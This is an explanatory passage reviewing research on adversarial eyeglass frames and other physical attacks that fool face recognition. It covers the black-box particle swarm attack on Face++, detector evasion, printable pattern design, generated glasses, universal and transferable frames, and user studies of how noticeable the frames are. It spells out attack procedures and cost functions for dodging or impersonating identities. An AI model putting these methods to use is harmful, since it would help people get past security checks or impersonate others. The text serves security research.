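Simulation is most useful for ruling attacks out. Sharif and colleagues state in their 2018 paper that failure with edited pictures implies failure with real objects, because the wearer has less control over the image than the person editing the file. This is a sensible working rule, but it isn't guaranteed to hold, because gradient descent can miss a pattern that exists and real frames can cast shadows that the edited picture leaves out.

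Success in simulation is only weak evidence that an attack will work in front of a camera. When the team printed frames made by the 2016 method and wore them in the later study, dodging succeeded 67 percent of the time on average and impersonation 31 percent. However, a computer can test random pairs of celebrities who would never visit the laboratory, and it can repeat each attack under identical conditions. This makes differences between models of different sizes easier to measure in simulation than with three volunteers.

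The 2018 paper adds a control that the 2016 simulations lacked, a test with ordinary glasses. The team generated realistic frames that were not designed to deceive and pasted them onto test photographs. These glasses caused the ten-person Oxford model to give a wrong name 7.81 percent of the time, and the 143-person model 26.87 percent of the time. The researchers suspected the errors arose because some people never wore glasses in their training photographs. After they added pictures with glasses to the training data, the rate fell to 4.6 percent or less.

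Ordinary glasses cannot explain a dodging rate of 100 percent, and they almost never caused the recognizer to name a chosen person. But part of the 2016 dodging success may have come from a recognizer that was unused to glasses of any kind. This possibility matters more for the commercial test, where randomly coloured glasses alone dodged recognition in several pictures.

### Searching for glasses on Face++

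*AdvFaces* (2019) calls the eyeglass attacks impractical because they need white-box access. The 2016 paper had already partly addressed this objection with a black-box attack on Face++, a commercial service from the Chinese company Megvii that trains a recognizer on labelled photographs uploaded by the customer. For each picture submitted, Face++ returned the three most probable names with confidence scores, but it did not explain what the scores meant. It allowed 50,000 free queries a month.

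The researchers gave Face++ the photographs they had used for their own ten-person model. Because dodging had worked so easily, they concentrated on impersonation. They pasted glasses onto a photograph of one person, the source, and tried to make Face++ identify that person as someone else, the target.

Without parameters there is no gradient to compute, so they used particle swarm optimization, a search method loosely modelled on flocks of birds. The swarm consists of 25 pairs of glasses with random, smoothly varying colours. In each round, the program submits all 25 and gives each a cost. It then shifts every pair's colours partly towards the best version of that pair so far and, more strongly, towards the best pair that any member of the swarm has found. The cost is

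rank of target × top score ÷ target's score

if the target is among the three names returned, and 50 if not. Suppose the target is Chloe and Face++ returns Ana 60, Ben 25 and Chloe 15. The cost is 3 × 60 ÷ 15 = 12. If another pair of glasses returns Ana 45, Chloe 30 and Ben 25, the cost falls to 2 × 45 ÷ 30 = 3, so the swarm moves towards that pair. The cost reaches its minimum of 1 when Chloe comes first.

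This search stalls when the target is missing from every response, because all 25 pairs then cost 50 and no direction looks better than another. The researchers' solution was to impersonate other people on the way:

1. Submit the unedited photograph. If the target is among the three names, aim for the target. If not, aim for the name in second place.
2. Run the swarm for up to 50 rounds with this aim, and stop if any pair of glasses puts the real target first.
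3. If the target appeared among the three names at any point, aim for the target next and start from the glasses that made it appear.
4. If it never appeared, aim for the most frequent name not yet tried, starting from the glasses that produced it. Give up if there is no such name.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for at most 15 searches.

The team tested four pairs of people and ran each attack three times, starting from different random glasses each time. It chose two pairs at random and two because the target was not among the top three matches for the source's photograph. All 12 runs succeeded.

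| Source | Target | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Clive Owen, actor | Third author | 109 |
| Drew Barrymore, actress | Second author | 134 |
| A laboratory colleague | First author (Sharif) | 25 |
| The same colleague | Clive Owen | 59 |

The averages match whole rounds of 25 queries if the researchers rounded fractions up. In that case, the 12 runs took 39 rounds, or 975 queries, about 2 percent of one month's free allowance. Sharif and colleagues conclude that limiting the number of queries will not always stop such an attack.

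An average of 25 suggests that, in all three runs for the third pair, one of the first 25 random pairs of glasses was enough, before the swarm search had made any improvements. This is probably because Sharif was the only person who wore glasses in the training photographs. The researchers suspected that their own ten-person model tended to identify anyone in glasses as Sharif, and Face++ learned from the same photographs. The paper does not report how often random glasses alone would have succeeded for the other pairs, so the contribution of the search is hard to measure.

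The small number of names also helped the attacker. Each response listed three of the ten names, so the target was fairly likely to appear and guide the swarm's search. With 2,622 names, each response would list only about 0.1 percent of them, and the search might need many more intermediate targets. *AdvFaces* reports that a later black-box method, by Dong and colleagues, needed at least 1,000 queries to produce a realistic altered face. That task is different, but the result is a reason not to treat 25 to 134 queries as typical of attacks on commercial face recognition.

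An attacker can also develop an attack on one model and use it against another. Sharif and colleagues tested this in their 2018 paper with dodging glasses from a newer method. Edited pictures built against the Oxford-based models also fooled the OpenFace models in 63 or 88 percent of attempts, depending on the number of people enrolled. Pictures built against the OpenFace models fooled the Oxford-based models in only 10 to 12 percent of attempts.

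*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) studies login systems built on a public service such as Amazon Rekognition. Some companies disclose which service they use, so an attacker can buy access to it and prepare faces that match unusually many people. The attacker then makes only 5 to 30 login attempts on the real system. When the system wrongly accepts one ordinary stranger in 10,000, the attack succeeded 2.03 to 8.17 times as often as the same number of attempts by ordinary strangers. The absolute risk is still small. Thirty ordinary attempts would succeed about 0.3 percent of the time, and eight times that is about 2.4 percent. Limits on login attempts therefore help, but they don't restrict the queries an attacker makes to the public service beforehand.

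Researchers still test attacks on Face++. *Flux-Guard* (2026) describes a method that alters people's photographs to protect them from face recognition. It reports high average similarity scores between the altered photographs and the chosen targets on Face++ and Alibaba's Aliyun service. This experiment also used digital images.

### Press reports of a test nobody wore

Sharif and colleagues tested Face++ only with glasses edited into image files, and they state that they did not try to make the glasses. Several news reports confused this test with the separate trials in which the researchers wore printed frames. Motherboard reported that "the specs" fooled Face++ 90 percent of the time, but the paper reports 12 successes in 12 runs. ID Tech Wire named Face++ as the software that the patterned frames had fooled.

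Nextgov's *All it Takes to Steal Your Face* (2016) explained that the researchers had edited the glasses onto a picture and that the success rate could be lower in the real world. Biometric Update's *CMU researchers develop glasses that dupe facial recognition* opened with a success rate of up to 100 percent against commercial-grade software and gave the same warning only near the end. Both articles also reported that the team had the same success against the software behind Alibaba's "smile-to-pay" feature. The researchers had attacked a ten-person recognizer they set up on Face++, not a payment system.

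### Hiding a face from the detector

Most face recognition systems detect the faces in a picture before identifying them. An attacker who evades face detection avoids recognition without being mistaken for someone else, which suits a person who wants privacy without casting suspicion on a stranger. Sharif and colleagues also expected these attacks to transfer between systems more easily, because face detection depends less than recognition on who is enrolled.

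They attacked the Viola-Jones detector, a method from 2001 that was then the most widely used. It cuts a picture into many small windows and passes each one through a series of increasingly complex classifiers. A window counts as a face only if every classifier accepts it, so the attacker needs to fool just one. Each classifier runs many simple tests, each of which compares one feature of the window with a threshold and adds one of two fixed numbers to a sum. If the sum is too low, the classifier rejects the window.

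Gradient descent cannot work on this detector directly, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves every test on the same side of its threshold, so the sum stays the same. The researchers replaced each test with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve whose steepness depends on a number k. If a feature is 0.1 above its threshold, the original test gives 1, while the sigmoid gives 0.73 with k = 10 and 0.99995 with k = 100. A larger k matches the test more closely but makes the curve almost flat at that point, leaving little slope to follow. The team searched for the k that fooled the detector with the smallest change. Unlike the eyeglass objectives, this attack's objective penalizes the size of the change.

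The researchers took 20 frontal photographs of celebrities, allowed changes anywhere on the face, and aimed at the first classifier in the detector's series. The detector missed the face in 19 of the 20 edited pictures, but the changes averaged 16.06 units per pixel, enough to be noticeable. The team then added glasses, a blond wig, bright contact lenses, black paint under the eyes and a winter hat, all chosen for their colour and contrast. With these accessories, the attack worked on all 20 photographs and the average change fell to 3.01 units.

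The lower figure appears to cover only the fine adjustments made after the accessories were added, so it understates how different the person looks. Those adjustments are much smaller than the average printing error of 22.9 units the team had measured for its glasses. Without the adjustments, a person wearing the hat and wig might not escape detection, and the researchers left that test for later.

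## Trials with people wearing printed glasses

An attacker who wears glasses cannot set pixels exactly, because the pattern passes through a printer, the light in the room and a camera. Printing and scanning alone shifted pixels by 22.9 units on average. The invisible whole-face changes in the simulations averaged only 1.7 units, so they would be lost. The standard deviation was 38.2, so some colours barely changed and others changed a lot. The bold colours on eyeglass frames are harder to lose, but Sharif and colleagues still had to change the search for a pattern before they could print the frames and wear them.

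### Patterns that survive a printer and a camera

Two photographs of the same face always differ a little, and a pattern tuned to one of them may fail on the next. The attacker therefore takes a set of photographs, X, and looks for a single change r that works on all of them. To impersonate a target t, the search minimises

sum over all x in X of loss(x + r, t)

with the same loss as in the simulations. Suppose X has two photographs. One pattern gives the target 90 percent on the first and 5 percent on the second, for losses of 0.11 and 3.00. Another gives 45 and 41 percent, for losses of 0.80 and 0.89. The second pattern has the lower total, so the search prefers it, although the first does better on one picture.

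Cameras record abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels poorly, and colours in natural images mostly change gradually. The researchers therefore added a penalty called total variation:

TV(r) = sum over all pixels (i, j) of √( (r(i,j) − r(i+1,j))² + (r(i,j) − r(i,j+1))² )

Each term compares a pixel with the next one in its row and the next one in its column. A single row of pixels with values 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 has a total of 0.3. A row with values 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5 covers the same range but has a total of 0.9.

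No printer can produce every colour. To find out what theirs could do, the team printed a palette with a fifth of all colours, photographed it, and obtained more than 10,000 printable colours, which they reduced to a representative set P of 30. The non-printability score of a pixel p̂ is

NPS(p̂) = product over all p in P of |p̂ − p|

and the score of a pattern is the sum over its pixels. A pixel that matches a printable colour scores zero. If the printer could make only three greys, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a pixel of 0.6 would score 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.008, and a white pixel of 1.0 would score 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08. With 30 colours, the penalty falls almost entirely on extreme ones. A pixel at a distance of 0.5 from each of them scores about one billionth, while a pixel at a distance of 0.9 scores 0.04.

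Printers also get colours slightly wrong, even those within their range. The team recorded the colour the printer produced for each colour they requested, then requested whichever one would print closest to the colour they wanted.

The full search minimises

sum of losses + 0.15 × TV(r) + 0.25 × NPS(r)

and for dodging it uses the loss for the wearer's own name with the sign reversed. The researchers found that the two weights worked well, but each run took too long for them to explore many others.

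### The 2016 trial

Sharif, Bhagavatula and Bauer wore the glasses themselves, while Reiter, the fourth author, lived too far away to take part. They attacked the recognizers that could identify 10 and 143 people, both trained on their faces. Each of them had five photo sessions of 30 to 50 pictures, in a room without exterior windows. They wore no glasses in the first session, and the team used those pictures to build the patterns. In the other four, they wore one pair for dodging and one for impersonation against each recognizer. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. The team printed the frames on glossy photo paper for about $0.22 a pair, cut them out and attached them to real glasses.

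The recognizers named all three people correctly in every picture without glasses. The table shows how often the glasses worked. In the last column, an impersonation counts only if the target's probability passed a threshold, 0.85 for the smaller recognizer and 0.90 for the larger.

| People the model knows | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
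| 10 | Bauer | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 | Bhagavatula | 97.22% | Sharif | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 | Sharif | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 | Bauer | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Bhagavatula | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 | Sharif | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Everyone dodged recognition in at least 80 percent of pictures, but Sharif needed larger frames to do so against the smaller recognizer. With ordinary-sized frames, which cover about 6 percent of the picture, that recognizer identified Sharif correctly every time. The team suspected that the model linked glasses with Sharif. Frames covering 10 percent of the picture raised Sharif's dodging rate to 80 percent. The Clive Owen attempt also required these larger frames, but they are easier to notice.

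Impersonation depended heavily on who was trying to pass for whom. It worked every time for two of the six pairs and about one time in six for two others. Sharif and colleagues point out that one success in six may be enough to get past a door that allows unlimited attempts, though not one that locks after a few. With a threshold, average success over the six pairs fell from 68 to 54 percent, and the two weakest impersonations never passed, so more attempts with the same pictures would not have helped those two.

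The thresholds were realistic. With them, the recognizers accepted genuine users about 92 percent of the time. The smaller model made no false acceptances, and the larger had a false acceptance rate of 0.4 percent. Eliminating the larger model's false acceptances would have cut its acceptance rate for genuine users to 41 percent, which the researchers considered unusable.

The trial shows that a printed pattern can work in front of a real camera, at least for these wearers in this room. It is less useful for estimating how often dodging would succeed elsewhere. The impersonations are stronger evidence of the pattern's effect than the dodging is, because none of the five sessions used ordinary glasses, which caused many errors in the later simulations. Part of the dodging may therefore not be due to the pattern.

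### A network that draws glasses

The researchers also wanted the frames to look like ones a shop might sell, but they could not express this as a formula. They tried changing only some of the colour channels of plain frames and evolving symmetric and repeating patterns, with little success. They then defined realism by example. They released a first version of this method, adversarial generative nets (AGNs), at the end of 2017 and published it in a journal in 2019.

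AGNs build on the generative adversarial network, the pairing of a generator and a discriminator that Zhang and colleagues used to reconstruct faces, and add the recognizer under attack as a third network. As Sharif and colleagues describe it, the attack has six steps:

1. Collect real designs. The team ran 430 image searches and got 26,520 pictures, including cups, vases and company logos. A classifier trained on 250 hand-labelled pictures kept 8,340 that showed glasses on a white background. A program then copied the colours and texture of each design onto one fixed frame shape, twice with random variation, which made 16,680 training pictures. It also replaced any colour the printer could not produce.
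2. Train the generator and discriminator on these designs, without any recognizer. The generator learns to turn 25 random numbers into a picture of frames.
3. Begin the attack. The generator draws frames, and the program pastes them onto photographs of the attacker and passes the result to the recognizer, whose parameters stay fixed.
4. Calculate two directions for adjusting the drawn frames. One, d₁, makes them look more real to the discriminator, and the other, d₂, makes the recognizer more wrong. The program shrinks the longer of the two to the length of the shorter and moves the generator along 0.25 × d₁ + 0.75 × d₂. In alternate rounds it updates the discriminator instead, so that the test of realism keeps improving.
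5. Stop when the frames fool the recognizer, or after one pass through the designs. Longer runs produced frames that people would notice.
6. Draw 48 pairs of frames, test them on edited photographs, and print the best.

For dodging, the team measured the recognizer's error as the total probability of all other names minus p, the probability of the wearer's name. Since the probabilities add up to 1, this equals 1 − 2p. If the glasses lower p from 0.87 to 0.26, the measure rises from −0.74 to 0.48. For impersonation, the measure is 2p − 1, where p is the target's probability. The team chose this measure over the 2016 logarithmic loss because training finished sooner.

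The shrinking in step 4 matters because the two directions can differ greatly in length. If d₁ were a hundred times longer than d₂, simply adding them would produce glasses that look good but don't fool the face recognizer. The same method can also include other goals, such as evading a network that detects attacks.

The team also applied the method to handwritten digits, training ten AGNs, one for each digit, to generate 600,000 pictures. A highly accurate digit recognizer misread 8.34 percent of them. An automatic filter then kept the tenth of the misread pictures that a person was most likely to be able to read, which left 5,004. The AGNs draw each digit from scratch instead of slightly altering an existing picture, so a defence that looks for small changes to a known picture has no original to compare the digit with.

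### The 2019 trial

The same three researchers wore AGN glasses in front of the four recognizers from their later simulations, two built on the Oxford network and two on OpenFace. All four had been trained on pictures of people in glasses.

The team also made the patterns work better when the wearer moved. For each attack, the wearer put on 3D-printed frames marked with green dots, and the camera took 45 pictures as they moved their head up and down, from side to side and in a circle. The program used the dots to locate the frames in each picture and fitted the pattern to them. The wearer then repeated the movements on video with the finished glasses, and the team tested every third video frame, about 75 per attack. They did the same with glasses made by the 2016 method. All results in the table are percentages of video frames.

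| Recognizer | Wearer | Dodging, AGN | Dodging, 2016 method | Target | Targets tried | Impersonation, AGN | Impersonation, 2016 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 10 | Sharif | 100 | 0 | A colleague | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Oxford, 10 | Bauer | 97 | 98 | Milla Jovovich | 2 | 88 | 63 |
| Oxford, 10 | Bhagavatula | 96 | 100 | Brad Pitt | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Oxford, 143 | Sharif | 98 | 0 | Alicia Keys | 2 | 89 | 0 |
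| Oxford, 143 | Bauer | 100 | 87 | Ashton Kutcher | 2 | 28 | 0 |
| Oxford, 143 | Bhagavatula | 100 | 82 | Daniel Radcliffe | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| OpenFace, 10 | Sharif | 81 | 0 | Brad Pitt | 2 | 28 | 0 |
| OpenFace, 10 | Bauer | 100 | 100 | Brad Pitt | 2 | 65 | 43 |
| OpenFace, 10 | Bhagavatula | 100 | 100 | The same colleague | 1 | 98 | 67 |
| OpenFace, 143 | Sharif | 100 | 36 | Carson Daly | 1 | 60 | 0 |
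| OpenFace, 143 | Bauer | 97 | 97 | Aaron Eckhart | 4 | 99 | 92 |
| OpenFace, 143 | Bhagavatula | 100 | 99 | Eva Mendes | 2 | 53 | 3 |

On average, dodging worked in 97 percent of frames with AGN glasses and 67 percent with the older ones. Nearly all of this gap comes from Sharif, who averaged 95 percent with AGN glasses and 9 percent with the older ones. For Bauer and Bhagavatula, the averages were 99 and 95 percent. The 2016 explanation, that the recognizer linked glasses with Sharif, fits the new results less well because the new recognizers had been trained on pictures of everyone in glasses. The trial shows that AGNs help a wearer for whom the older method fails, but it gives little evidence of whether they help other people dodge.

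For impersonation, the researchers report averages of 70 percent for AGNs and 31 percent for the older method. The paper also gives an AGN average of 68 percent, which matches the twelve results in its table. Sharif's results alone don't explain the advantage of AGNs, since the other two wearers averaged 67 percent with AGNs and 46 percent with the older method.

Both AGN averages leave out failures. When an impersonation did not work, mainly because the glasses contained colours close to pure black or white that the printer could not reproduce, the team picked another target at random and tried again, going through 22 targets to get 12 results. If the ten abandoned attempts had a success rate of zero, the average over all 22 would be 37 percent. The team seems to have tested the older method only on the 12 remaining targets, which favours AGNs in the comparison. Some of the 12 impersonations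 were also weak, such as the Radcliffe one, which worked in 3 percent of frames, or about two of 75.

Requiring high confidence has a similar effect. Across the 12 pairs, the target's probability passed the recognizer's threshold in an average of 37 percent of frames. Four impersonations never passed. In each of the other eight, more than 20 percent of frames did, so a cautious operator would still have let some of these attackers in.

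### Head angle and lighting

During the trial, the wearers moved their heads through about 13 degrees up and down, 17 degrees from side to side and 4 degrees of tilt. That is close to the average difference in head pose between two random photographs of celebrities, but small compared with the range a ceiling camera records as people walk underneath.

The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor multiplies the odds of success, to all the frames. Against the Oxford-based recognizers, each degree of turning or nodding away from the camera multiplied the odds by 0.94, so ten degrees roughly halved them. An attack that worked 90 percent of the time face-on, which is odds of 9 to 1, would have odds of about 4.8 to 1 at ten degrees, or an 83 percent success rate. Against OpenFace, each degree of nodding up or down multiplied the odds by 1.12, while the regression's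 figures imply that each degree of sideways tilt almost halved them. Attacks on the 143-person models had about 0.6 times the odds of attacks on the small ones, and colours that were hard to print also lowered the odds.

To test the effect of lighting, the team placed a 150-watt lamp to the wearer's left and varied the brightness from about 110 to 850 lux, roughly from a dim corridor to a bright shop. They had first measured how the printed colours changed with the light and built this into the training. Wearers of AGN glasses dodged recognition in 96 percent of frames and impersonated their targets in 61 percent, about as well as in the first trial, although this time they kept their heads still. Without the lighting model, Sharif's dodging rate fell from 88 to 40 percent, but that comparison covers only one wearer and four recognizers, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

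### Glasses for many people and other recognizers

Making a pattern for one person takes time and photographs, but one that works for strangers could be mass-produced, so the researchers trained generators on photographs of several people at once. The frames began to look odd when the groups were large, so the researchers sorted people with similar faces into groups of ten and trained one generator per group.

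The researchers tested these universal glasses only on edited pictures, because testing them on people would have needed too many volunteers. When they trained on 100 of the 143 people, ten pairs of glasses were enough for 92 percent of the remaining people to dodge the Oxford-based recognizer and 94 percent to dodge the OpenFace one. When they trained on only five people, five pairs let more than half of the others dodge. In the 2019 lecture *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Bauer reports that a single pair worked for over 50 percent of people and five pairs for over 85 percent on the Oxford-based model.

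A person counts as successful in these figures if any pair in the set works, so a buyer would still need to know which pair to wear. The team also picked the best sets from 100 candidates by their success on the same test pictures, which makes the rates somewhat optimistic.

An attacker can also save effort by building glasses against a recognizer they own and wearing them in front of a different one. To test this, the researchers took video frames that had dodged one type of recognizer and gave them to the other type. Frames made against the Oxford-based models fooled OpenFace 44 to 52 percent of the time, and frames made against OpenFace fooled the Oxford-based models 20 to 28 percent of the time. Both rates were higher than those for ordinary generated glasses pasted onto test photographs, which caused errors in 14 to 22 percent of cases on OpenFace and 3 to 5 percent on the Oxford-based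 models. An attacker who relied on transfer would still fail about half the time or more. On edited pictures, universal glasses transferred about as well as glasses made for one person, with 82 percent of attacks carrying over from the Oxford-based model to OpenFace and 26 percent the other way.

### From video frames to outcomes

Whether the glasses are useful depends on the wearer's goal as well as the success rate per frame. Bauer gives the example of glasses that make a recognizer wrong in 90 percent of frames. He suggests they would defeat a laptop's face login every time but be useless for staying unrecognized at a political protest. An attacker at a login screen needs the glasses to work in only one frame, while a protester needs them to work in every frame.

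If each frame succeeded or failed independently, the chance of staying unrecognized over n frames would be qⁿ, where q is the success rate per frame. With 75 frames, this is about 0.04 percent (one in 2,700) for q = 0.9 and 10 percent for q = 0.97, the average for AGN dodging. A login needs only one frame to work, which has probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Even the Radcliffe glasses, with q = 0.03, would succeed in 90 percent of 75-frame attempts, provided the login had no confidence threshold.

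The independence assumption is rough because neighbouring frames show the same face and glasses in nearly the same position and light, so if one frame fools the recognizer, the next probably does too. Success also varies between wearers and recognizers, so an average combines cases that nearly always work with others that rarely do. In the 2019 trial, at 97 percent success per frame, the formula predicts that about one of the 12 dodging videos would have no recognized frames, but seven had none. The formula therefore makes hiding look harder than it was in the laboratory, but someone at a protest would face many more frames from more angles than the trial covered.

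Researchers now sometimes report success rates both per frame and per video. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, reflect a second person's face off a sheet of glass in front of the camera so that the two faces blend. The attack succeeded against the face recognizer AdaFace in 8.35 percent of frames. With about 85 frames per video, more than 99 percent of videos would have at least one success if frames were independent, but only 27 of 100 did. Against another recognizer, ArcFace, the attack succeeded in 32.75 percent of frames and at least once in 99 of 100 videos. The tests used faces on a laptop screen instead of live people, varied the strength of the reflection during each video, and set the recognizers to a lenient threshold that accepts 5 percent of wrong matches, so the results are useful mainly as a warning against calculating one rate from the other.

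### Later attacks with real objects

In the survey *Face De-Identification*, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) credit the 2016 frames with establishing the approach that later physical attacks on face recognition followed. Researchers have since used stickers on hats, printed face masks, 3D-printed face coverings and projectors. The survey's criteria for such attacks are whether someone can make them, whether they keep working under changing conditions, how much attention they attract and how well they work once captured by a camera. The 2016 paper addressed all four, but only in a single room.

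Sharif later moved to Tel Aviv University and adapted the glasses attack to near-infrared cameras, which many access-control systems use because they work in the dark. Cohen and Sharif's *Accessorize in the Dark* found that face recognition with these cameras was no harder to fool. Some researchers had expected it to be, because near-infrared pictures have one channel instead of three and change less with the light. The attack kept the smoothness penalty but replaced the printability score with a simpler one. The printer could produce greys between 40 and 180 on a scale of 0 to 255, so each pixel outside that range was penalized by its distance from it. Printed glasses dodged recognition in 98 percent of attempts and impersonated the target in 78 percent. Dodging still worked 97 percent of the time against a recognizer trained to resist such attacks, but impersonation fell to 37 percent.

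Attackers also need less access than they did in 2016. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) built a grey forehead patch without knowing the recognizer's parameters. They tried adding random blurred spots, kept whichever spot most reduced ArcFace's similarity score between two pictures of the same person, and repeated this for 10,000 to 20,000 queries. The patch does not have to be redesigned for each wearer. Ten people wore it while walking towards a camera, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63 to 72 percent of frames, and FaceNet, which was not used to design the patch, did so in 92 to 99 percent.

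In tests on edited pictures, a strip copied from a stranger's forehead fooled FaceNet 64 to 68 percent of the time, compared with about 86 percent for the patch. Much of the patch's apparent transfer to FaceNet may therefore come simply from covering the forehead. The strip fooled ArcFace only about 6 percent of the time, so the patch's effect there is much harder to explain that way. However, a forehead patch lacks the everyday look that made glasses appealing for attacks.

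Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, avoided printing by showing the pattern on a smartphone held near the mouth. They built the pattern against three public recognizers and tried it on a commercial face-recognition camera whose workings they did not know. Five volunteers made 125 attempts per method. The camera failed to identify the user 48 percent of the time, and 56 percent when the search included a penalty on total variation, which favors smooth patterns. Three earlier methods had success rates of 24 to 28 percent on the same phone. The researchers had argued that smoothness matters less on a screen. The higher rate with the penalty suggests that it may still help, though a difference of ten attempts among five people could be chance.

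The largest of these trials had the least encouraging result for attackers. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) searched for simple stripes and chevrons that anyone could paint on their face in five to ten minutes. They took 1,120 photographs of 20 people with and without the paint, and tested ten face recognizers. On computer-generated pictures of painted faces, the best pattern had cut average accuracy to 26 percent. On real faces, it lowered accuracy only from 99.5 to 80 percent, while a random pattern lowered it to 95 percent.

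Accuracy again varied widely between recognizers. With the best pattern, it dropped to 49 and 55 percent on two versions of FaceNet, but stayed above 90 percent on all three recognizers that use transformers, a newer network design, and at 95 percent on the largest recognizer of the older type. The photographs were sharp and evenly lit, which made the recognizers' task easier than it would be on a street. Several participants also said that their phones would not unlock while they wore the paint. The researchers suggest that phones require a very close match, so a change too small to hide someone from a surveillance system can still lock them out of their phone.

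## Whether people notice the attack

The trials with printed glasses measured how often the recognizer failed, but the attack also had to go unnoticed by people near the camera. Sharif and colleagues chose glasses in 2016 partly because wearing them is natural, which gives the attacker an innocent explanation. They made the colours change smoothly, both to avoid attracting attention and to suit the camera. Going unnoticed matters less when someone unlocks a stolen phone in private than at an airport, where a human operator may be watching the recognizer's results.

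Other researchers tried to hide the attack completely. In *Invisible Mask* (2018), the attacker uses infrared light, which people cannot see, from a device small enough to escape attention. Bystanders don't notice the attack, but the attacker would have a hard time giving an innocent explanation for the hidden lamp if somebody found it. The 2016 team had rejected an earlier pair of light-emitting glasses for a similar reason.

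The 2016 paper contains no evidence from onlookers. It says the results strongly suggest that an attack could go unnoticed, but acknowledges that inconspicuousness is subjective and that only studies with people could measure it adequately, which it leaves for later work. In the 2019 lecture, Bauer treats inconspicuousness as unproven for the 2016 glasses and as achieved by the newer ones, based on a user study.

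### Real designs and generated ones

For that study, Sharif and colleagues recruited 301 people in the United States through Prolific, a service for finding research participants, and told them the team was developing an algorithm for designing eyeglass patterns. Each person saw 15 real designs and 15 attack patterns in random order and labelled each one as real or algorithm-made. All 30 had the same frame shape and differed only in colouring. The attack patterns came from AGNs, the 2016 method, or a version of the 2016 method that limited how much any colour value could change.

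None of the pictures was photo-realistic, so the researchers did not expect participants to mark every real design as real. They counted attack glasses as inconspicuous if participants marked them as real about as often as real glasses, with no statistically significant difference. The table compares the share of each group that participants marked as real.

| First group | Second group | Odds ratio |
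|---|---|---|
| Real designs, 61% | All AGN patterns, 47% | 1.71 |
| AGN, for edited pictures, 49% | 2016 method, for edited pictures, 31% | 2.19 |
| AGN, for edited pictures, 49% | 2016 method with colour limit, 30% | 2.24 |
| AGN, for printing, 45% | 2016 method, for printing, 34% | 1.59 |
| AGN, for edited pictures, 49% | AGN, for printing, 45% | 1.19 |
| AGN, for edited pictures, 49% | AGN that also fools an attack detector, 43% | 1.28 |
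| AGN, dodging for one person, 52% | AGN, dodging for many people, 38% | 1.80 |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A share of 61 percent means odds of 61 to 39, or 1.56, and 47 percent means 0.89. The ratio of these odds is about 1.76, which matches the reported 1.71, allowing for rounding. The paper describes real glasses as 1.71 times "as likely" to pass, but 1.71 is the ratio of the odds. Real glasses were 1.3 times as likely to pass.

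AGN patterns as a group did not pass the researchers' own test for being inconspicuous. People marked them as real 47 percent of the time and marked real designs as real 61 percent of the time, a statistically significant difference. Someone answering at those rates would label about 57 percent of the pictures correctly, compared with 50 percent by guessing. The AGN patterns were still much better than the 2016 patterns, for which the figure is about 65 percent. Patterns made for harder tasks looked less natural, especially when one pair of glasses had to work for many people.

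The researchers put more weight on the best patterns. Participants marked the top half of the real designs as real at least 60 percent of the time. The most convincing 26 percent of AGN patterns for edited pictures and 14 percent of those for printing also reached that level. According to Bauer, the most realistic tenth of the printed glasses looked more realistic than the average real pair.

An attacker could not count on those patterns doing equally well with new viewers, because the same ratings were used to select and score them. If every AGN pattern had exactly a 47 percent chance of passing each time, about 31 percent of the patterns would still reach 60 percent by luck with ten ratings each, and about 11 percent would with 30 ratings each. The description of the study does not give the number of ratings per pattern. The attack also has no step for choosing the most convincing frames,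 since it prints whichever candidate fools the recognizer best.

The difference between the study and a guard's job is a larger limitation. Participants judged flat pictures of frames, without a face or glossy paper. On a real person, the paper's edges or shine might give the attack away. But the participants knew that half the task was to spot fakes, and few people in a corridor examine a stranger's glasses for that. A loud pattern can also look computer-made without making anyone suspicious. The "real" designs had lost some realism too, because a program had copied their colours onto a standard shape, and participants called 39 percent of them algorithm-made. The study is good evidence that AGNs draw more believable patterns than the 2016 method, but only indirect evidence that a wearer would pass unnoticed.

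### Close in numbers, different to the eye

Limiting the colour changes did not make the 2016 patterns any more believable. Yet most researchers studying adversarial examples relied on such limits to hide attacks, and did not ask people whether they noticed the attacks.

They were usually working on a different sort of concealment. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish an indistinguishable change, which nobody could detect even beside the original, from a non-suspicious input, which only has to look genuine. Disguises belong to the second type, because a guard normally has no undisguised version of the face for comparison. Szegedy's altered photographs belong to the first, and researchers checked them with an Lp norm:

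‖x − x′‖ₚ = (sum over all pixel values of |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance between the original picture x and the altered picture x′. L∞ is the largest change to any value, and L0 is the number of values that changed. An altered picture counts as similar if its distance from x is at most some limit ε.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) conclude in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a small Lp distance between two pictures is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to look alike.

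People can miss a change to an image even when its Lp distance is large. For example, a white line on black might be stored as a row of pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. Moving the line one place to the right gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Nobody would notice this in a photograph, but two pixels have switched between black and white, so L∞, the largest change to any value, is at its maximum of 1. Logan Engstrom and colleagues had already used slight rotations and shifts to make networks classify a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. In each of those two small photographs, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values changed, and some value moved by at least 0.87 on a scale of 0 to 1. A defence built to resist small Lp changes does not protect against such attacks.

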